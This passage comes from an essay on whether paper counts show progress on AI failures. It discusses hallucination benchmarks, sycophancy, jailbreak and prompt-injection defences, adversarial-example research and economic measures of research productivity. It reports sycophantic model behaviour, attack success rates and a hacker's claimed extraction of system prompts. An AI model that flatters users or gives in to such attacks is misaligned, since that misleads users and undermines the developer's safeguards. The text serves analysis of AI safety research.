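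When the researchers stated the scoring rules in the question, the remedy improved the scores at every penalty. Ordinary accuracy, which carries no penalty, also rose, but only by one or two points and with a different remedy, in which the researchers told the models never to decline and had them choose the better of two answers. The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

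#### Did the products change?

There is some evidence of change at OpenAI, where three of the preprint's four authors worked. According to the *Nature* paper, the company's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate but made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. This supports what Kalai and colleagues argue in a plain-language summary, that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a model can decline when it is uncertain.

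However, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini in August 2025, and the preprint followed in September. The publication could not have caused the change, although the same internal work might have led to both. Someone looking only at the order of model generations and the year of the paper could mistake this for a case of a published method becoming a fix.

OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model, and OpenAI expects much lower error rates in ordinary use.

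Figures from other tests also vary widely. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 60.1% correct and 12.9% unsure on a test called 100Q-Hard. The remaining 27% were wrong if correct, unsure and wrong are the only possible outcomes. The correct share is about 1.5 times the 41% of Claude Opus 4.6, though the digest describes it as nearly double.

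Another test, AA-Omniscience, defines the hallucination rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The website Live in the Future gives rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers amount to about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 43%). The AI Index reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models on a new accuracy benchmark.

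Rates also depend on how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which represents most use, but measures capabilities at the highest. The two sets of results therefore describe the same model under different conditions.

None of these figures measure the error rate in everyday use, and several of the tests use deliberately difficult questions. Kalai and colleagues say hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Products have therefore improved even though the main benchmarks still favour guessing.

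### Safeguards against jailbreaks

Developers combine several kinds of safeguard against jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports training the model to resist attacks, running classifiers that make harmful help harder to obtain, and making the model more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. It also retests the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

At least some of this comes from published research. Training a model on attacks is a long-established idea in research on adversarial examples, and OpenAI gives a reference for GPT-Red, the automated attacker it uses in training and testing. But OpenAI describes the new training techniques only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how much those techniques draw on the hundreds of published defences.

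OpenAI's results on prompt injection show why outside tests are useful. On OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The two tests use different attacks and settings, which could explain the gap, and both show a large improvement.

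A model can also do well in normal use and still be vulnerable to attack. The AI Index reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark, but that all the models tested did worse when testers used jailbreaks.

### Tracing a fix back to a paper

Researchers could look for links between papers and products in several kinds of record:

| Record | What a match would show | Main weakness |
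|---|---|---|
| Papers cited in system cards | The developer acknowledges the work | The citation may be for a test or background |
| Authors hired by developers | Someone at the company knows the method | The author may now work on something else |
| Reuse of published code | Someone has built on the method or test | Most product code is private |
| Patents | The company claims an invention | It may never use the invention |
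| Results on responsible-AI benchmarks | The developer tests for the failure | Testing for a failure doesn't fix it |

System cards are the easiest place to start because they are public and describe particular models, but simply counting their references would be misleading. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cites work on GPT-Red for both training and testing, and HealthBench for a test of health advice. Of these, only the GPT-Red references could support a claim that cited work contributed to a fix. Someone would have to read the text around each reference to tell how the work was used, as with citations between papers.

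Differences between companies' cards would also distort the comparison. The blogger thezvi observes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards leave out many things that Anthropic's include. A company that writes longer cards may cite more papers without using more published methods.

Hiring records would reveal connections that don't appear in references, because a company that hires someone who published a jailbreak defence may adopt the idea without citing the paper. But people change subjects, and a company may hire an author for general skill. Most of the Kalai preprint's authors were already at OpenAI, so that connection can be found without hiring records. Even then, as with GPT-5-mini, shared employment doesn't establish whether the paper or the fix came first.

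Code and patents can show that a specific technique matters to a company, but they reveal little about its products. A developer can copy a published method into private software without outsiders seeing it. A patent application normally becomes public 18 months after filing, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

Benchmarks measure outcomes more directly than paper counts do, but developers publish too few results. According to the AI Index, almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, while reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains sparse". A missing result could mean the company didn't run the test, ran it and didn't like the score, or used an internal test instead. The GPT-4o case was an example of the first, because OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test.

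A stronger study would combine these records. Researchers could take, say, 50 published methods for reducing sycophancy, check each one for citations in system cards, authors who work at AI developers, and reused code, and then ask the developers which methods they had tried. If they found evidence that five were used, the share adopted would be at least 10%. The true share could be much higher, because developers can use a method without disclosing it.

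#### Fixes without papers

Developers also deploy fixes they never publish, as the shortage of papers on content filters suggests. OpenAI fixed the April 2025 failure by changing the system prompt and restoring an old model, neither of which required a new research result. OpenAI's two accounts of the failure don't include the text of the new instructions. Fortune reported that the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and compared them.

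Fixes like OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o can be quick and effective without teaching other developers much. OpenAI could restore an earlier version because it had one that behaved better, but a company whose earlier models were just as sycophantic couldn't do the same. The rollback still improved a product that 500 million people were using each week, though it didn't add to the count of papers on sycophancy.

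## Can paper counts distinguish a neglected failure from an intractable one?

Paper counts alone can't distinguish a neglected failure from an intractable one, because they don't measure how far the failure has declined or how much work the papers represent. Even so, people often interpret a persistent failure as neglected if it has few papers and as hard to fix if it has many.

A low count can also be a sign of difficulty. Suppose 20 researchers each spend six months on a failure, and only two find anything worth publishing. Ten researcher-years went into the problem, but the count is two papers. The next funder may think hardly anyone has tried. Counts can also easily miss work done inside companies or work that calls the failure by another name. A failure that people noticed only last year will have few papers whether it is hard or easy to fix.

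A high paper count is weak evidence that a failure is hard to fix. Many of the papers may describe the failure rather than try to fix it, or may repeat one another. Developers may also leave a working remedy unused, as they might with the consistency check that reduced both wrong answers and accuracy. And a failure said to persist may be much rarer than it was, with its rate down from 20% to 2%, for example.

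A failure can be both neglected and intractable if few people have worked on it and more work wouldn't help. A funder needs to know how much each additional unit of effort would reduce the failure.

### Progress per unit of effort

Economists have a measure for this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, call it research productivity:

**research productivity = progress ÷ research effort**

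The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind that growth rose by a factor of 18. Each unit of effort therefore produced an eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues measured effort mainly by research spending. They divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers it could have hired, so that rising pay wouldn't look like rising effort. Spending also covers equipment, gives less weight to less skilled researchers (who earn less), and includes projects that never lead to a paper.

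For diseases they used papers after all, because spending on each disease was difficult to find. They took publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, as the effort, and years of life saved as the progress. The results depended heavily on which publications they counted:

| Disease | Fall in productivity, all publications | Fall in productivity, clinical trials only |
|---|---|---|
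| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 8.2-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.3-fold | 25.3-fold |

By all publications, cancer research was almost as productive in 2006 as in 1975. By clinical trials, it was about a fifth as productive.

Productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder. Slow early progress on a new AI failure would therefore be weak evidence that the failure is intractable.

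Duplicated work can also lower productivity. Bloom and colleagues' main analysis does not adjust for this separately, but they still find a decline in productivity when they repeat the analysis assuming that doubling the effort yields only 68% more ideas (2^0.75 = 1.68).

### Two failure classes compared

Suppose class A has 2,000 papers, and its failure rate has fallen from 20% to 10%. Class B has 100 papers, and its rate has fallen from 20% to 18%. We can measure progress with a natural logarithm, which treats every halving of the failure rate as the same amount of progress:

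**productivity = ln(old failure rate ÷ new failure rate) ÷ effort**

| Class | Effort, in papers' worth of work | Progress | Progress per 1,000 papers' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| B, published work only | 100 | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| B, with unpublished work | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Failure B looks three times as tractable as failure A based on published papers alone. If unpublished work brings the total effort on B to the equivalent of 1,000 papers, A looks more than three times as tractable as B, even though neither failure rate has changed.

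The order reverses once B's effort exceeds the equivalent of about 304 papers, so that its 100 papers represent less than a third of the work. If A has unpublished work too, the order reverses when the share of B's work that is published is less than a third of the share for A. This can happen within the 20% to 80% range assumed earlier for companies, since 20% is a quarter of 80%.

There is also more than one reasonable way to measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work by Bloom and colleagues, questions their choice of scale as the benchmark. In percentage points, B starts out four times as productive as A instead of three times, which hardly matters here. But a class that falls from 2% to 1% has made as much progress as A on a logarithmic scale and only a tenth as much in percentage points.

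The two classes may also be at different stages of research. If A's first 100 papers cut its failure rate from 20% to 15%, they were 2.7 times as productive as B's 100 papers. In that case, A's average is lower only because its later papers achieved less. For the same reason, B's average does not reliably predict what its next 100 papers would achieve.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

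Researchers have a reason to study a failure that embarrasses companies year after year, but they may stop writing about one that developers fix early. Persistent failures could therefore have more papers than others even if every paper helped reduce the failure it covered.

Results also lag behind effort. Suppose a class of failure has 1,000 papers, half of them from the past year, and methods take a year to reach products. Only 500 papers could have affected the current failure rate, so dividing the improvement by 1,000 halves the apparent progress per paper. The error is largest for fast-growing subjects, which include most AI failures.

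Papers that study a failure without trying to fix it, such as attack papers on jailbreaks, also make the failure look less tractable, because they add to the measured effort without contributing to a fix.

General improvements in models have the opposite effect. A new model may hallucinate less because it is larger or has better training data, even if hallucination research contributed nothing. Bloom and colleagues similarly note that ideas from other industries raise the measured productivity of the industry that benefits. If class B's fall from 20% to 18% came from a general upgrade, its 100 papers may have achieved nothing.

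### Adversarial examples as a historical test

Adversarial examples in image classifiers are a good test of whether many papers on a failure imply that it is intractable. An attacker changes a picture too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier mislabels it. Researchers discovered this weakness in neural networks more than a decade ago.

The literature on adversarial examples is very large. Carlini (2018), a security researcher who kept a running list of these papers, counted over 1,000 on a page last updated in November 2019. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda has continued it with a classifier trained on the original entries, and the classifier had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

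That makes about 16,500 papers, but many of them aren't about image classifiers. The recent additions include work on jailbreaks, prompt injection, backdoors and malware detectors. The classifier that selects the papers also includes any that it scores as at least 40% likely to belong, so some entries are probably mistakes.

Researchers measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every small change an attacker could make. In practice, they try only some strong attacks, so the measured figure can be too high. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a standard network that labelled 94.78% of ordinary images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Other networks do better, but Salvatore and colleagues say even these are far less robust than human vision.

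They propose a geometric explanation. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Natural photographs of cats vary along only about 20 of these dimensions. The images that the standard network confidently labels "cat" vary along about 3,060, and most of these images look like noise to people. The network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that almost any picture of a dog lies close to it, so a small change to the picture is enough to make the network label it "cat".

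In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 real networks and found that those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. This supports their explanation, although a correlation can't establish that lowering the regions' dimension would make a network more robust.

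If they are right, the problem is hard for a reason unrelated to the number of papers. Thousands of defences against particular attacks might achieve little, because they would leave the cause in place.

Other researchers put more of the blame on how the field works. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers develop a defence against one attack, someone devises another attack, and a new defence follows. Each round produces papers, but an attacker needs only one method that the latest defence doesn't cover.

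Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, add in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that many tests of defences have lacked rigour. They consider even the "toy" problem of small changes to images largely unsolved. The record of many papers and little progress could therefore mean that the problem is hard, that the field has used its effort badly, or both.

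Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are harder still. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful output, and an attacker can type anything, whereas attacks on image classifiers normally stay within a fixed limit. Automated searches for the worst attack also did less well than human experts, though the evidence dates from 2024.

Progress is also hard to measure because researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites studies in which such judges were often only slightly better than random guessing. If the measured failure rate is unreliable, any estimate of research productivity based on it is unreliable too, even if we know the effort exactly.

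Rando and colleagues claim no progress in their title, but they argue only that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. OpenAI's later results on prompt injection, including those on an outside company's benchmark, suggest that some progress is possible.

### How medicine compares research with need

Medical researchers judge neglect by comparing publications with the harm a disease does. They measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of life lost to illness, disability or early death, and compare each disease's share of publications with its share of DALYs:

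**relative attention = share of publications ÷ share of disease burden**

A value below 1 means that a disease gets less research than its burden would suggest. *Gaps between research and public health priorities in low income countries*, a review of research on Cambodia, reports the shares in this table, from which I have calculated the last column:

| Condition | Share of burden in 2004 | Share of publications | Relative attention |
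|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 0.4% | 15.3% | 38 |
| HIV | 5.4% | 24.0% | 4.4 |
| Non-communicable diseases | 34.5% | 7.7% | 0.22 |
| Conditions around birth | 12.5% | 1.2% | 0.10 |

A high value doesn't necessarily mean that research money was wasted. If earlier work helped reduce malaria, that success would make the remaining research look excessive.

Changes in the ratio can also mislead. *How does academia respond to the burden of infectious and parasitic disease?* reports that these diseases' share of publications fell from 17.04% to 12.84% over two decades. Their share of the disease burden fell faster, from 24.34% to 15.02%, so the ratio of publication share to burden share rose from 0.70 to 0.85. The number of publications also grew throughout.

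*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* found that high-income countries publish far more than others, so their priorities strongly influence worldwide totals. In low-income countries, research followed the local disease burden more closely than those totals suggest.

*Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* covers publications from 1999 to 2021. Cancers received more research than their share of the disease burden, and cardiovascular diseases received less. By this standard cardiovascular disease is neglected, yet Bloom and colleagues found that heart-disease research had become much less productive. Both can be true, because comparing research with burden measures need, not the return on effort. The studies also cover different years and places, and Bloom and colleagues used deaths in the United States.

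AI research has no equivalent of the DALY. To compare hallucination with sycophancy in this way, someone would have to measure the harm from invented court cases and bad personal advice on the same scale, then estimate how often each occurs.

### An experiment with known effort

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) avoid many of these problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by controlling the effort and measuring the outcome themselves. They had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks and hallucination, in small open models.

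For each failure, the agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it, train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU (a specialised AI chip), and get a score. The rules prohibited copying answers from a stronger model. The score on each benchmark was:

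**share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)**

A model that improves from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The overall score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero if its result on any one of them did not improve.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also helped on an unseen benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

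That comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the cost of GPUs and of building the system. Across the project, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, which would need about 800 GPU-hours of training.

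None of the ten failures was intractable on these benchmarks. Published research also seems to have helped. Of the sycophancy methods, 98% built on the synthetic-data approach that Wei and colleagues published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the sycophancy gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though each figure comes from a single run. Sycophancy in these small models may have persisted partly because nobody had adapted known methods to them, but 71% of the gap remained even with the review.

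The experiment is less informative about neglect because Chen and colleagues chose failures that were already widely studied and had public benchmarks. They didn't test whether the agents could make progress on a neglected failure, or whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice, because many tasks in alignment research are hard to check. An apparent success on such a task could be mistaken for evidence that the problem is tractable.

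#### What one paper does to the count

All this work produced one paper covering ten failures. A title search for "sycophancy" or "hallucination" would miss it. A search of abstracts would find it under sycophancy, jailbreaks and deception, but not under hallucination, which the abstract doesn't mention. Someone who read the whole paper could reasonably count it as one paper on each of the ten failures, or as a tenth of a paper on each.

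The agents wrote an average of about 160 short papers per failure, more than twice the 70 papers in Ye and colleagues' review of sycophancy research. If agents began posting such papers publicly, they could add more papers in two days than people publish in several years. The total would barely change if the same work were counted as a single paper.

### Better measures of effort

Staff numbers, grant money and computing power measure research effort more directly than paper counts do, but outsiders rarely see them broken down by failure. Bloom and colleagues had a similar problem with companies that researched other things besides chips. For some estimates, they allocated a company's research spending to semiconductors according to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors. At Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010.

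An analyst could make a similar estimate for an AI company by multiplying the size of its safety team by the share of the team's papers that concern jailbreaks. The result would depend on the assumptions and would still reflect some of the bias in what the company publishes. For the chip industry, estimates of the fall in productivity ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how the spending was assigned. All of them showed a fall, and knowing the direction is often enough to answer a funder's question.

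Grant records include amounts and dates, and dividing the amounts by researchers' wages would make different years comparable. These records cover universities and non-profits much better than companies. Computing power is useful for comparing methods that require training, but it would understate the effort spent on reducing a failure when people do so mainly by writing better instructions or filters.

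Failure rates before and after a known change in effort would be more informative than any of these totals. Suppose a company doubles its sycophancy team and leaves its hallucination team unchanged. Over the next year, on the same tests, sycophancy falls from 20% to 12% and hallucination from 20% to 16%. If general improvements would have reduced both by the same amount, the extra staff account for half of the eight-point drop in sycophancy. If both had fallen to 16%, the extra staff would seem to have made no difference, at least within a year.

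OpenAI's response to the sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025 might have provided such a test. But the company promised new release tests and then brought out a new generation of models, and it hasn't published how many people worked on the problem before or after.
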